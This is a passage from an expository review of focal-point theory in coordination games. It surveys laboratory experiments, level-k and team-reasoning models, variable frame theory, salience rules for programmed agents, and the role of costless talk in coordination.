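In their story, an Italian couple must meet for dinner but can't contact each other. In the battle of the sexes game, they choose between a steak house, which he prefers, and a pizzeria, which she prefers. In the pizza night game, they choose between two equally good pizzerias, only one of which is Italian. She enjoys pizza more than he does, so she'll have the better evening at either place, but neither prefers one pizzeria to the other. The payoffs below use £13 and £8, the values in one version of the experiment.

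| Game | Both choose the first option | Both choose the second option |
|---|---|---|
| Pure coordination | 8, 8 | 8, 8 |
| Pizza Night | 13, 8 | 13, 8 |
| Battle of the sexes | 13, 8 | 8, 13 |

People agreed more often in Pizza Night than in the battle of the sexes, even when one player received £17 and the other £4, so inequality alone doesn't explain why they do badly in the battle of the sexes. Inequality may make coordination somewhat harder, since they still agreed less often than in pure coordination, but Isoni and colleagues conclude that conflict of interest is the main obstacle. Players apparently accept a smaller share fairly readily when no other match would give them more.

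### Can a stronger label overcome conflict?

The failures with X and Y may have happened only because X was a weak label. Rojo Arjona, Sitzia and Zheng tested this in *Overcoming coordination failure in games with focal points* (2022), using pictures of a pie cut into two, three, seven or eleven slices, one red and the rest white. Two players earned money if they chose the same slice. In the games with conflict, one white slice favoured the second player, while the red slice and any other white ones favoured the first. Adding white slices made the red one more conspicuous without changing what it paid.

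Each of 210 students saw pies with only one number of slices. With two slices, the results broadly matched the earlier failures. With eleven, students chose the red slice about 20 per cent more often than with two, both when payoffs were equal and when interests conflicted, even though random choice would have made red far less common. Conflict still made students less likely to choose red. In a further set of games, the matches differed in how unequal their payoffs were or how much they paid in total, and making red stand out more had little effect in most of them.

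The researchers then showed all four pies to another 98 students. This group chose the red slice more often in almost every game, and the number of slices no longer made a significant difference. Rojo Arjona and colleagues suggest that once players had noticed red as a solution in the large pies, they applied it to the small ones. If so, people can learn to use a label even when their partners and payoffs keep changing and they get no feedback.

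The more salient label can also belong to the match that pays both players less. In an example from Bodoff's working paper *The Power of Focal Points is Strong* (2020), each player receives 5 if both choose blue and 10 if both choose green, although Mehta and colleagues had found that blue was more salient than green. When Bodoff gave players choices like this with no further context, they followed the payoffs, and the labels made almost no difference.

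The result changed when players chose between labels in response to something else, such as a picture. For example, two players might see a photograph of a lake, with a prize of 5 for matching on "lake" and 10 for matching on "desert". In games of this kind, Bodoff found that players mostly chose the label they found more salient, even though the other paid more and was less risky. The payoffs seemed to matter only when the two labels were almost equally salient. Players may partly have felt that one label was the correct answer, as in a quiz, but this could also help them coordinate if they expected their partners to feel the same way. In Bodoff's games, both players always preferred the same match, so the finding doesn't contradict the failures in the battle of the sexes.

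### What laboratory games leave out

These experiments are good evidence that labels change people's choices, but they cannot show how often people would coordinate in daily life, where a couple who get separated may return to the place where they found each other last time. Most researchers deliberately exclude such history by having strangers play once or by withholding the results until the end.

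The agreement rates above are probably higher than strangers from different countries would achieve, because students at one university share more knowledge. Three of the experiments took place at the University of East Anglia, where Norwich is an obvious answer. In a comparison by Jackson and Xing, cited by Isoni and colleagues, Indian players were more likely to follow a label that favoured one of the players, while Americans responded more when the label pointed to an equal split. A cue that works well within one group may therefore fail between members of two groups, even if both groups notice it.

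## What reasoning leads two people to the same option?

Two people who both tick the upper left corner of a grid may have reasoned differently. One may have guessed where most people would tick and done the same, while the other may have looked for a square that both of them could identify. Level-k models describe players who predict what their partner will choose. Theories of team reasoning describe players who look for a plan that would work for both.

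### Predicting the partner

In level-k models, players differ in how many steps they think ahead. A level-0 player doesn't reason strategically and, in models of focal points, picks whatever comes to mind (primary salience). A level-1 player expects a level-0 partner and chooses whatever level-0 players pick most often (a form of secondary salience). A level-2 player expects a level-1 partner, and so on.

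Let *p*ₖ(*x*) be the probability that a level-*k* player chooses option *x*. A player one level higher expects to earn

*p*ₖ(*x*) × the payoff from matching on *x*

by choosing *x*, if a failed match pays nothing. The player chooses the option for which this is highest. When every match pays the same, that is simply the partner's most likely choice.

Cognitive hierarchy models are close relatives in which players take all the lower levels into account. If *f*₀ is the share of level-0 players in the population, *f*₁ the share of level-1 players, and so on, a level-2 player thinks the partner will choose *x* with probability

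[*f*₀*p*₀(*x*) + *f*₁*p*₁(*x*)] / (*f*₀ + *f*₁).

Players at higher levels use the same formula with more terms.

Suppose two players must choose the same word from "rose", "tulip" and "hammer". Level-0 players pick rose 45 per cent of the time, tulip 35 per cent and hammer 20 per cent. The population is 20 per cent level 0, 50 per cent level 1 and 30 per cent level 2.

| | Rose | Tulip | Hammer |
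|---|---|---|---|
| Level-0 choices | 45% | 35% | 20% |
| Level-1 choices | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| What level 2 expects of a partner | 84% | 10% | 6% |
| Level-2 choices | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Choices in the whole population | 89% | 7% | 4% |

Two players in this population match about 80 per cent of the time, compared with 36.5 per cent for two players who just picked a word. A mild preference for roses is enough to produce this increase if players at level 1 and above know about it. Many level-k models assume that nobody is actually at level 0. Level-0 players then exist only in the beliefs of level-1 players, much as in Lewis's account of players who believe that others act on impulse.

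### Looking for a joint plan

A player who uses team reasoning asks "What should we do?" The player works out which rule would serve both players best if both followed it, and then does their own part.

For the three words, one possible rule is "choose the word you like best". If people's favourites match the level-0 choices above, this rule succeeds 36.5 per cent of the time. "Choose the odd one out" succeeds every time if both players see that only one word isn't a flower. Team reasoners therefore choose hammer, while level-k players choose rose. Team reasoning also explains why people who need to match numbers choose 1 more often than a favourite number.

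Team reasoning also resolves the Hi-Lo puzzle, because both players choosing Hi is the better plan. A level-k player may choose Hi too, but bases that choice on a prediction about the partner.

Some results from the previous section are easier to explain with level-k reasoning. When Gneezy and Rottenstreich's students had to match on Lincoln, Washington or Tianjin, most chose a president. Only about a quarter of those who picked freely had chosen Tianjin, so at least one president must have been more popular, and a level-1 player would choose a president.

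Level-k reasoning can also explain why a ten-cent difference in prizes made players give way, while a one-dollar difference made them insist. Suppose a player thinks there is a 52 per cent chance that the partner will choose the partner's own favourite. With prizes of $5 and $5.10, giving way earns 0.52 × $5 = $2.60 on average, and insisting earns 0.48 × $5.10 = $2.45. With prizes of $5 and $6, giving way earns the same $2.60, but insisting earns $2.88. If most players are at level 1, both sides tend to give way in the first game and insist in the second. Team reasoners who cared about their combined earnings would have used the label X in all these games, because either match pays the pair the same total.

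### Pickers, guessers and coordinators

Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2010) compared the two accounts in *Explaining Focal Points*, using experiments in Amsterdam and Nottingham with 14 questions in each city. They gave the same options to three groups. Pickers chose whatever they liked, guessers tried to guess what a picker had chosen, and coordinators tried to match one another.

The guessers were an addition to the design that Mehta and colleagues used in 1994. Coordinators might choose differently from pickers simply because they are wrong about what pickers choose, and any such mistake would show up in the guessers' answers. If cognitive hierarchy theory is right, coordinators should favour the same option as guessers, because both are trying to predict what comes to other people's minds. If coordinators consistently favour something else, they must be reasoning differently.

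*Focal Points Revisited* (Bardsley and Ule, 2012) describes two questions on which coordinators did favour something else. One offered four makes of car: Ford, Ferrari, Porsche and Jaguar. Pickers most often chose Jaguar and guessers most often chose Ferrari, but coordinators most often chose Ford. The researchers had expected this because Ford is the only ordinary make. Two players who both decide on "the ordinary car" are certain to match, while two who decide on "a luxury car" still have three to choose from.

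In the other question, the options were three 10s, two 9s and one 8, and a match on a higher number paid more. Most pickers and guessers chose a 10, but the coordinators' most common choice was the 8. If players can't tell the 10s apart, two players who both choose a 10 match one time in three and earn about 3.3 on average. They earn 4.5 on average if both choose a 9, and 8 for certain if both choose the 8. The coordinators were therefore not just choosing the largest number, or the number that guessers expected people to pick.

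The Amsterdam experiment strongly supported team reasoning, but the Nottingham experiment supported cognitive hierarchy theory. Bardsley and colleagues used a questionnaire to investigate why the results differed and concluded that how people reason depends on the context in which they choose. They doubted that a single simple theory could explain focal points. That leaves the harder task of predicting which contexts lead to which kind of reasoning.

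### Do players just assume a random partner?

The economist Herbert Gintis objected in 2003 that team reasoning is unnecessary. A player can assume that the partner is equally likely to choose any option, and choose whatever earns the most on average. In Hi-Lo, this leads both players to Hi without either asking "What should we do?"

Gintis's explanation can also account for the choice of Ford. Suppose players sort the cars into "the ordinary car" and "a luxury car", and a level-0 partner is equally likely to choose either description. Choosing Ford then matches the partner half the time, while choosing any particular luxury car matches only one time in six. Bardsley and Ule point out that much of the evidence for team reasoning fits this explanation equally well.

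They tested the two explanations with a game that Gintis himself had suggested. Two players each choose a whole number from 1 to 10. If the numbers match, each player wins that many units of money. If they differ, each player loses the larger number. The best plan for both is to choose 10, but that choice has the worst average payoff against a partner who chooses at random.

| Number chosen | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
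|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff if the partner chooses the same number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| Average payoff if the partner chooses at random | −5.3 | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.3 | −8.0 |

In Amsterdam in 2006, 44 people played this game both with a partner who chose freely and with one whose number a computer chose at random. They started with 30 units, worth €15, from which the experimenters could deduct losses. Both versions affected a real partner's earnings, so concern for the partner could not explain a difference between the versions.

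Nearly two-thirds of players chose 10 when their partner chose freely, and only 7 per cent chose 2 or 3. When a computer chose the partner's number at random, only 6 of the 44 players chose 10. If players had assumed that ordinary partners chose at random, they would have made much the same choices in both versions. Players didn't respond very well to the random version, since their most common choice was 1, which earns slightly less than 2 or 3.

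Players might still have chosen 10 because it is a salient number. In a second experiment, with 90 people, Bardsley and Ule kept the numbers from 1 to 10 but changed which match paid the most. Players had to work out the best number from clues. It was 7 in the easiest version, 8 in the next and 5 in the hardest. In the easiest version, a match on a prime number paid the number's full value and any other match paid half. In the hardest, players had to find the power to which 9 must be raised to give 59,049.

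The best number was the most common choice in all three versions, and about half of the players chose it. Each player then chose again, knowing that a computer had given their partner the best number. They chose that number about as often as before, so those who missed it did so more because of the arithmetic than because they distrusted their partner. Distrust still had some effect. A lower number limits the possible loss, and 26 of the 35 players whose two choices differed had chosen a lower number when their partner was free to choose.

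These results answer Gintis's objection fairly well but don't rule out every cognitive hierarchy model, because Bardsley and Ule tested only the version in which level-0 players choose at random. They conclude that the evidence supports both team reasoning and a cognitive hierarchy in which level-0 players follow salient labels. Games with only two equally good options, such as heads or tails, require the second explanation because neither option is the odd one out.

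### Does level 0 stay the same in other games?

A level-k model's predictions depend on what level-0 players do, which researchers often have to assume because they can't observe it directly. If they can choose a new level 0 for each game, they can fit a model to almost any result. A more demanding approach is to assume that people's first impressions of a set of labels stay the same when the rules change.

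Much of the dispute over this reasoning is about hide-and-seek games. A hider and a seeker each choose one of several boxes. The seeker wins if they choose the same box, and the hider wins otherwise. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to choose every box with equal probability. In experiments in the 1990s, Ariel Rubinstein, Amos Tversky and Dana Heller labelled four boxes A, B, A and A. Hiders chose the third box most often. Seekers chose it even more often than hiders did, so seekers won more than the one time in four that equilibrium predicts.

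In *Fatal attraction*, Crawford and Iriberri (2007) explained this pattern with a level-k model. They assumed that level-0 players are drawn to the B, because its letter is unique, and to the As at the two ends. The third box is then the least salient, so level-1 hiders choose it. Level-2 seekers expect this and look there. Level-2 hiders sometimes choose it too, because they expect level-1 seekers to look somewhere more obvious. With enough players at levels 2 and 3, the third box becomes popular with both sides, and more so with seekers.

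In *How Portable Is Level-0 Behavior?*, Hargreaves Heap, Rojo Arjona and Sugden (2014) tested whether the same level 0 could explain choices in several games. Their experiment used 36 sets of four or eight boxes, each set with an intended odd one out, such as "love" among "hate", "detest" and "dislike". Some of the 280 students played hide-and-seek, while others played coordination games and discoordination games, in which both players won by choosing different boxes.

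Researchers can run the test without knowing what level-0 players find salient. If coordinators mostly choose the odd one out, a level-k model implies that level-0 players choose it most often too. The researchers could then work out what each level should do in the other games. For example, a level-1 hider avoids the odd box, and so does a level-2 seeker, who expects the hider to avoid it. The table shows which levels should choose the odd box and how often students actually chose it.

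| Role | Levels that should choose the odd box | Students' choices, four boxes | Students' choices, eight boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 79.0% | 76.0% |
| Discoordinator | 2 and 4 | 22.8% | 15.4% |
| Hider | 3 and 4 | 15.0% | 8.6% |
| Seeker | 1 and 4 | 27.5% | 25.3% |

In the last three roles, levels 1, 2 and 3 each choose the odd box in one role, and level 4 chooses it in all three. If the mix of levels is the same in every role, the average share choosing the odd box in these roles must be

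(1 + 2 × the share of level-4 players) / 3,

which is at least one-third. The actual averages were 21.8 per cent with four boxes and 16.4 per cent with eight. Allowing for mistakes lowers the predicted minimums to 31.0 and 27.6 per cent, still well above what the students did. The model also implies that the number of boxes should make little difference, but hiders and discoordinators chose the odd box significantly less often when there were eight.

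Hargreaves Heap and colleagues also criticise Crawford and Iriberri's earlier explanation of hide-and-seek. When Rubinstein and colleagues used the same A, B, A, A labels in a coordination game, most players chose B, which suggests B is the most common level-0 choice. But in Crawford and Iriberri's best-fitting model, the As at the ends are more salient than B. Hargreaves Heap and colleagues also calculated that plausible models of this type could fit 7 of the 18 broad patterns that might have appeared in the data, so a good fit is weaker evidence than it seems.

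### Crawford's reply

In *"Fatal Attraction" and Level-k Thinking in Games with Non-neutral Frames*, Crawford (2018) rejects the assumption that level 0 must be the same in every game. He thinks a strategically naive player can still tell the difference between trying to match someone and trying to avoid them. He adds that many people use team reasoning in pure coordination games, so level-k models should not be expected to explain those games as well as hide-and-seek.

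This would reconcile the model with the data, but it makes level 0 harder to specify. Hargreaves Heap and colleagues had argued that level 0 is supposed to describe what players do before they think strategically. If it changes with the purpose of the game, it already includes some of the strategic thinking that the model is meant to explain.

Crawford also thinks that counting the patterns a model could fit is the wrong way to judge it, because the patterns aren't equally likely. He gives more weight to the trouble rival theories have explaining why hiders and seekers behave differently. He and Iriberri had tried a model that kept the assumption of equilibrium but in which seekers liked salient boxes and hiders disliked them. It worked only if the effect was twice as strong for hiders, and they had no explanation for the difference.

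The pattern was less clear in the newer experiment. In the games most like the original ones, seekers chose the less salient middle box 61 times out of 185, when about 46 would be expected by chance. Hiders chose it 48 times, which is close to chance, and favoured the boxes at the ends. The seekers' behaviour fits the earlier finding better than the hiders' does.

Crawford also objected that labels with strong associations, such as "Hitler", could affect choices for reasons unrelated to coordination. This doesn't explain the main result, because Hargreaves Heap and colleagues found that even with neutral labels, the odd box was less popular outside the coordination games than the level-k model predicts.

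### Combining the two accounts

Crawford proposes a model that combines team reasoning, level-k reasoning and perhaps other methods. To make predictions, it would need to specify when people use each method. He knows of no definition of team reasoning for games other than pure coordination games. Bardsley and Ule applied it to games in which some matches pay more than others, but both players in those games wanted the same match. In the battle of the sexes, the players prefer different matches, so "What is best for us?" may have no single answer.

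Wolff's *Lucky Numbers in Simple Games* describes one way to combine the methods. Players begin with team reasoning. If that gives them no useful rule, they choose their "lucky number", the option they would bet on in a lottery. Some then realise that this is a bad idea if their opponent does the same, and choose at random instead.

Wolff asked 140 people to bet on which of four boxes a die would select, to find out which options people consider lucky. He used their bets to predict choices in hide-and-seek and discoordination games with the same labels. For coordination games, he used ratings of how conspicuous each option was. His procedure fitted the data at least as well as the alternatives he tried, nearly all of which had more adjustable parameters. A level-k model based on lucky numbers did clearly worse in coordination and discoordination games.

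This gives a simpler explanation of why seekers do better than equilibrium predicts. If hiders and seekers are drawn to the same lucky boxes, they will choose the same box more often than by chance, even if neither has thought several steps ahead. Wolff (2021) likewise found that hiders' choices cluster much like bets in a lottery, even though hiders do badly when they choose places where many seekers look.

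Wolff also measured the salience of the A, B, A, A labels in nine ways. The measurements mostly agreed, but none allowed a level-k model to reproduce the hide-and-seek results. His own procedure needs measurements too, since it can't predict how people will choose among a new set of labels until other people have rated those labels or bet on them.

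## Can salience be written into a formal model or a program?

Wolff's procedure requires collecting ratings for every new set of labels, which a programmer would rather avoid. Since the 1970s, economists have worked towards a model that starts from a description of the options rather than from ratings. Their main idea is that players choose between ways of describing the options.

### From stations to descriptions

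Gauthier introduced this idea in 1975 when he redescribed the choice between the two London stations. In his version, each player either seeks the salient station or ignores salience and goes to one of the stations at random. If a meeting is worth 5 to each player, the average payoffs are these:

| | Go to the salient station | Pick a station at random |
|---|---|---|
| **Go to the salient station** | 5, 5 | 2.5, 2.5 |
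| **Pick a station at random** | 2.5, 2.5 | 2.5, 2.5 |

If both players seek salience, they reach the better of two equilibria, as they do by choosing Hi in a Hi-Lo game. Gauthier replaced the question of why players should choose the salient option with the question of why they should choose the equilibrium that is better for both. Sugden finds the second question less puzzling, although standard theory also has trouble answering it. He credits Gauthier with the insight behind several later theories, including his own.

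The new table, though, leaves out the option of deciding to meet at Marylebone, the quieter station. The players now meet there only by luck, one time in four if both ignore salience. As Janssen (1997) explains in the survey *Focal Points*, Gilbert objected that anyone who thinks of seeking the salient station can also think of seeking the other one. If both players sought the quieter station, they would also earn 5, so the game again has two equally good equilibria. This is hard to avoid with only two options, because the quieter station stands out as the only one that isn't busy.

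The problem can disappear when there are more options. In one of Sugden's examples, two players see a circle and nine triangles and must mark the same shape. They match one time in ten if each picks a shape at random, one time in nine if each picks a triangle at random, and every time if both mark the circle. Reversing "mark the circle" gives "mark a triangle", which is a much worse plan.

### Variable frame theory

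The economist Michael Bacharach turned this into a general theory in 1993. He observed that players can deliberately choose an object only if they can mentally distinguish it from the others. Bacharach and Stahl (1997) set out the details in *Variable-Frame Level-N Theory*. A player's frame is the set of features, such as colour and shape, that the player considers when choosing. Each feature sorts the objects into groups. The player can deliberately choose an object that is alone in its group, but can only pick at random from a group of several.

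Suppose the objects are a cube and three balls. A player who notices shape can choose the cube, pick a ball at random or pick any of the four objects at random, while a player who notices nothing has only the last option.

Noticing more features can make coordination harder. For example, a row of wine bottles might contain one tall hock bottle and several claret bottles, all of different colours. A player who notices colour can single out any bottle, so "the green one" and "the brown one" would work equally well if both players chose the same description. Bacharach's theory excludes such solutions by a principle called symmetry disqualification. If a feature produces several groups of the same size, a solution cannot favour one of them over another. Shape still singles out the hock bottle. Players choose the remaining solution with the highest payoff.

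The result depends on how finely the players sort the colours. If one bottle is reddish and the others are different shades of green, "the reddish one" also becomes a possible solution. Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics found a similar difficulty in their approach, where game theorists advise the players. When the advice can mention more details, more pieces of advice meet their conditions, and the players need a further norm to choose between them.

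Players may also notice different features, and the theory assumes that they cannot form beliefs about a feature they have missed. For example, a player who hasn't noticed the shapes can't wonder whether their partner is thinking about shape. When a player does notice an obscure feature, they must consider whether their partner has noticed it too.

### A block with a faint grain

An example adapted from Janssen's survey shows how players can weigh this risk. Two players try to pick the same block from a set of ten wooden blocks, two red and eight blue. Both players notice the colours. One blue block has a faint grain, which each player notices with probability *v*.

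A player who doesn't notice the grain should pick a red block, because two players who pick red match half the time, while two who pick blue match one time in eight.

A player who sees the grain has a better-looking option, since only one block has it. But choosing that block succeeds only if the partner has seen the grain too, which happens with probability *v*. A partner who missed it will pick a red block. If everyone picks red, including those who see the grain, any two players match half the time. For players who see the grain, choosing the grained block is therefore the better joint plan only if

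*v* > 1/2.

The plan is also an equilibrium at lower values of *v*, down to one-third. If everyone else who sees the grain chooses the grained block, a player who also chooses it succeeds with probability *v*. Switching to red succeeds with probability (1 − *v*)/2, because only partners who missed the grain will pick red, and half of them will pick the other red block. When *v* is between one-third and one-half, players could settle on the grained block even though they would do better if they all picked red. Bacharach's theory assumes that they choose the better plan.

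| Probability of noticing the grain | Success of a player who sees the grain, if all who see it choose that block | Success of any two players under the same plan | Success if everyone picks red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 40% | 34% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 44% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 66% | 50% |

The third column includes players who miss the grain, and equals *v*² + (1 − *v*)²/2. It exceeds 50 per cent only when *v* is above two-thirds. If 60 per cent of people see the grain, they do better by using it, but those who miss it then succeed only 20 per cent of the time, and people as a whole would match more often if everyone picked red. A team reasoner who had to recommend a rule before anyone looked at the blocks would therefore recommend using the grain only if it were more noticeable than Bacharach's theory requires.

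### Testing the theory

To test such a prediction, researchers need to know how likely people are to notice each feature. Janssen warns that if researchers infer this from people's choices, they can explain almost any result. They would conclude that *v* was high if people chose the grained block and low if people chose red.

Bacharach and Bernasconi tried to avoid this in *The Variable Frame Theory of Focal Points* (1997). According to Janssen, they used earlier experiments with the same people, and the players' written reports, to estimate what players noticed. He judges that the theory, combined with these estimates, explained the results quite well. Bacharach and Stahl, more cautiously, think the experiments considerably support the general approach but give mixed evidence for its assumptions about rationality.

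They therefore combined frames with level-k reasoning. In their model, a level-0 player picks one of the groups at random and then picks an object within it. If only one of ten bottles is hock-shaped, a level-0 player who notices shape chooses it half the time and each of the others about 6 per cent of the time. A level-1 player who notices shape chooses the hock bottle. The model gives the same answer as Bacharach's original theory, without assuming that players look for the best joint plan.

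The two theories can be very hard to tell apart. Consider the ten blocks again. A level-0 player who sees the grain has three groups: red, plain blue and grained. This player chooses the grained block one time in three and each red block one time in six. A level-0 player who misses the grain chooses each red block one time in four and each blue block, including the grained one, one time in sixteen. A level-1 player who sees the grain does better by choosing that block if

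*v*/3 + (1 − *v*)/16 > *v*/6 + (1 − *v*)/4,

which requires *v* to exceed 9/17, or about 0.53. Bacharach's original theory puts the threshold at 0.5. An experimenter would need very precise measurements of what people notice to tell which theory describes them better.

### Who shares which labels?

Janssen's 1995 version allows objects to have any number of features. He showed that, apart from special cases, players who follow his procedure do better than players who ignore the labels and choose at random. Unlike Bacharach's version, his assumes that players do their part in the best equilibrium only when a single equilibrium is best. He thinks Bacharach's version assumes too much, because players who decide separately have no way to settle on one of several equally good equilibria.

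Sugden's version, also from 1995, keeps the ordinary table of payoffs but gives each player a private description of it. A random process assigns the labels, and success depends on how closely the two players' labels correspond. If both players see a list in the same shuffled order, they can match by choosing the first item, but if a computer shuffles the list separately for each of them, that rule is no better than a guess. Real cases often lie between these extremes, and the principle of choosing the best joint rule may then fail to coordinate the players. André Casajus developed this work further in *Focal Points in Framed Games* (2001).

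### Salience as a score

Another approach is to score every equilibrium without modelling what players notice. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* uses a salience function *S* that assigns each equilibrium *e* a non-negative number *S*(*e*). The focal point is the equilibrium with the highest number.

If both players score the equilibria with the same function and only one equilibrium has the top score, they will both choose it. If two equilibria tie for the top score, adding a small random amount to each score will almost certainly break the tie, but both players must add the same amounts, which is a strong assumption. If they drew the amounts separately, they would be choosing between the tied equilibria independently at random, as they do in standard theory.

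When the players' salience functions differ, there may be no focal point. One player might score heads far above tails while the other does the reverse, and adding randomness cannot resolve this disagreement.

Players with different functions can still succeed if they agree on which options are interchangeable. On a three-by-three grid, for example, turning or reflecting the grid can swap one corner for another, or one edge square for another, but the centre always stays in place. Players who disagree about whether corners are more salient than edges can still see that only the centre is not interchangeable with any other square. If several options are unique in this way, players must also agree on which of them is most salient.

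A four-by-four grid has no central square, so players need some other cue, such as the direction they read in. In *Using focal point learning to improve human–machine tacit coordination*, Zuckerman, Kraus and Rosenschein (2010) gave Schelling's grid to 81 students who write from right to left. Forty ticked the upper left corner, as most of Schelling's respondents had, but 32 ticked the upper right. These two corners contribute 0.39 to the agreement rate. If all 72 students had chosen the same corner, they would have contributed 0.79.

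### Two robots with the same rules

Programmers also need a way to calculate salience. In *Exploiting focal points among alternative solutions*, Kraus, Rosenschein and Fenster (2000) looked for general criteria that agents can use when they cannot communicate. Later researchers have built on four of their rules.

| Rule | Option it favours | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Uniqueness | The only one with some property | The red slice in a white pie |
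| Uniqueness complement | The only one without some property | The one house with no chimney |
| Centrality | The point around which the others are symmetric | The middle of a three-by-three grid |
| Extremeness | The largest or smallest | 1 among the positive whole numbers |

Whether a program finds an object by uniqueness or by its complement depends on which properties the programmer lists. The only house without a chimney is also the only house with a bare roof, so a program with "bare roof" on its list would find it by the uniqueness rule.

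Kraus and her colleagues tried two ways of applying such criteria. One used decision theory, which makes it easier to account for how much each option is worth to the agents. The other used step-logic, which represents reasoning as a series of steps and better captures how hard a solution is to find. They simulated both on randomly generated problems.

Zuckerman and colleagues describe a version in which two robots had to agree on one of a few objects as a meeting place. The robots reached the same focal point in a very high percentage of cases, but this is an easier test than coordinating with a partner the programmer did not design. As they point out, two agents that run the same algorithm can be expected to reach the same answer. In Sugden's terms, their labels correspond perfectly. A programmer who controls both robots could get the same result with an arbitrary rule, such as choosing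 the object with the lowest serial number, provided both could read the numbers.

### Learning what people will choose

Zuckerman and colleagues built programs to predict which option a person would choose when trying to match an unknown partner. They changed the list of rules slightly, replacing the two uniqueness rules with one called singularity and adding firstness, which favours the first option on a list or the nearest one in space.

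They illustrate the rules with the numbers 15, 18, 100, 8 and 13. 15 comes first and is one of only two odd numbers. 100 is in the middle, is the largest and is the only one with three digits. Counting one point for each kind of prominence gives 100 three points, 15, 8 and 13 two points each, and 18 none. An agent that chose the number with the highest score would pick 100.

Zuckerman and colleagues didn't expect every rule to matter equally, so they trained classifiers, programs that learn from examples, to predict which option a person would choose. The classifiers received only the scores for each rule and learned how much weight to give each one. The researchers compared these agents with classifiers trained on the raw details of each game, and with an agent that used the rules without learning.

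They collected choices in three games. In the first game, more than 275 internet users chose one of three identical piles of money on a coloured five-by-five board. In the second, 82 students chose one of five election candidates, described by sex, age, height and profession. In the third, 78 students chose one of seven shapes in a row. In each game, matching on any option was worth the same.

The classifiers trained on raw details did only slightly better than random guessing. With the rule scores, the share of choices they predicted correctly rose by 28 percentage points in the pile game, 22 in the candidate game and 18 in the shape game. Training time for the pile game fell from four hours to three minutes. The scores also helped to show which games were hard. When the most prominent pile scored far higher than the next, the agent chose the same pile as the person 78 per cent of the time,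 but it did worse when the scores were close.

Zuckerman and colleagues then ran three tests with changed games. In one, agents trained on the original pile game played on a board with a new shape and black-and-white textures instead of colours. In the other two, they trained new agents on harder versions of the games.

| Test | Raw details | Rules without learning | Rules with learning |
|---|---|---|---|
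| Three piles, changed board (random: 33%) | No better than random | About 45% | About 62% |
| Any of eight squares on a small board (random: 12.5%) | About 16% | Not given | About 34% |
| Three to seven shapes | 37% | 38% | 49% |

The result on the changed board is the most encouraging for a general model of salience. An agent that had learned how much people care about rare colours could apply that to rare textures, whereas knowledge about particular colours in particular squares couldn't be used on a new board. Success rates are still modest in the harder games, but no agent could have predicted every choice in them, because people's choices differ.

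The wording of a question can also affect people's choices, even when the options stay the same. When Zuckerman and colleagues asked "Heads or tails?", 23 of 30 people chose heads. When they asked "Tails or heads?", only 13 of 29 did. The agreement rate fell from 0.63 to 0.49, which is about what random choice would give. People seem to choose heads both by convention and because it usually comes first, and reversing the order made these two cues conflict.

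### When the partner wants something else

These classifiers assume that both players are equally happy with any match. Mizrahi, Zuckerman and Laufer (2020) built an agent for a version of the bargaining table, where the players' interests conflict. As *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* describes it, each player assigns every disc to one of the two players. The chosen player receives the disc's value if they agree, and both lose 20 per cent of that value if they don't. With five discs there are 32 ways to agree, and each is a Nash equilibrium.

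Suppose a player thinks the partner will leave them a disc worth 10 with probability *q*. Claiming the disc earns 10*q* − 2(1 − *q*) on average, and giving it up earns −2*q*, because both players lose points if they both claim the disc or each leaves it to the other. Claiming is better whenever *q* exceeds 1/7, so a player who cares only about their own points should give up a disc only if the partner is very likely to claim it. An agent for this game has to predict how determined its partner is to claim a disc, as well as which division stands out.

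The researchers collected choices from 93 students and compared them with three fixed strategies. One gave each disc to the nearer player, another claimed everything, and the third took account of how much the partner seemed to care about other people's payoffs. They used choices from 38 more students to train an agent to earn as much as possible. The agent used the distance to each disc, the partner's behaviour and the partner's apparent concern for others to predict what the partner would do.

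### Where does the list of features come from?

In all these models, somebody must specify which features players might notice. Janssen concedes this about variable frame theory, which explains how players should choose once they have estimated what their partner notices, but takes those estimates as given. If the estimates differ too much, the players may still fail to match. He concludes that the theory assumes some primary salience at the start.

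Zuckerman and colleagues object more strongly that theories based on labels justify answers after the fact. A theorist can say that people choose heads because heads conventionally comes before tails, but could have given a similar explanation if most people had chosen tails. Their own method reduces this problem, since its classifiers must predict choices they haven't seen, but doesn't remove it, because the researchers decided what would count as central or singular in each game. They also gave every pile the same score for extremeness because they thought that rule irrelevant. They had no automatic way to find the best rules for a new game.

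This objection can be answered by measuring the features separately, as Bacharach and Bernasconi did, and as Hargreaves Heap and colleagues did with their seven rules. Such measurements make the models testable, but each prediction then depends on the particular set of options and people measured.

A fixed list of features may also be wrong even when all of them are easy to see. Gneezy and Rottenstreich's students could easily spot the odd city, yet most did not choose it when the presidents were famous. Bacharach and Stahl could reply that a feature belongs to a player's frame only if the player is thinking about it while choosing, and the famous names may have drawn attention away from the categories. But they would need a model of attention to predict when the odd city would lose its appeal.

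In *The Doors of Perception*, Charness and Sontuoso (2022) present a model in which players can start thinking about a feature they had not been aware of, and they test it by varying which features people know about. The model relaxes the assumption that frames are fixed, but a theorist still has to specify the features that players could discover.

People can also use features that the researcher would never have listed. In a trial of the pile game with 14 computer science graduates, Zuckerman and colleagues expected players to choose the nearest pile. Many instead chose a pile in the same row or column as their starting square, even if it was further away. The researchers learned in interviews that these students worked in robotics, where it is better to keep a robot's turns to a minimum, and that they knew their partners came from the same class.

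The researchers had more success with a cue they added themselves. They gave the five election candidates surnames, including Cohen, a common name in Israel, where the students lived. The share who chose Cohen rose from 16 to 27 per cent. Adding a small bonus for Cohen improved the program's predictions by 9 per cent, but the researchers knew to add it only because they had picked the name for its cultural meaning.

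## When does costless talk help players coordinate?

Players who can talk can create a focal point for the game in front of them. If one says "take the red one", they don't need a list of features or a focal point supplied by habit or history. Farrell and Rabin find it surprising that economists give so much attention to silent coordination, since people who need to coordinate can usually talk to each other. But a costless message helps only if the listener has a reason to believe it, and the listener has fewer such reasons as the players' interests diverge.

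### When is an announcement believable?

In an example from Farrell and Rabin, Susan and Roberto work in the same building and want to have dinner together. The town has three equally good restaurants and a worse one at the railway station. Meeting at a good restaurant is worth 3 to each of them, and meeting at the station is worth 1. The station is the natural focal point for people who forgot to arrange a place, so without talking they may well end up there. If Susan says "I'm off to Eatery 2", one of the good restaurants, they can meet there instead.

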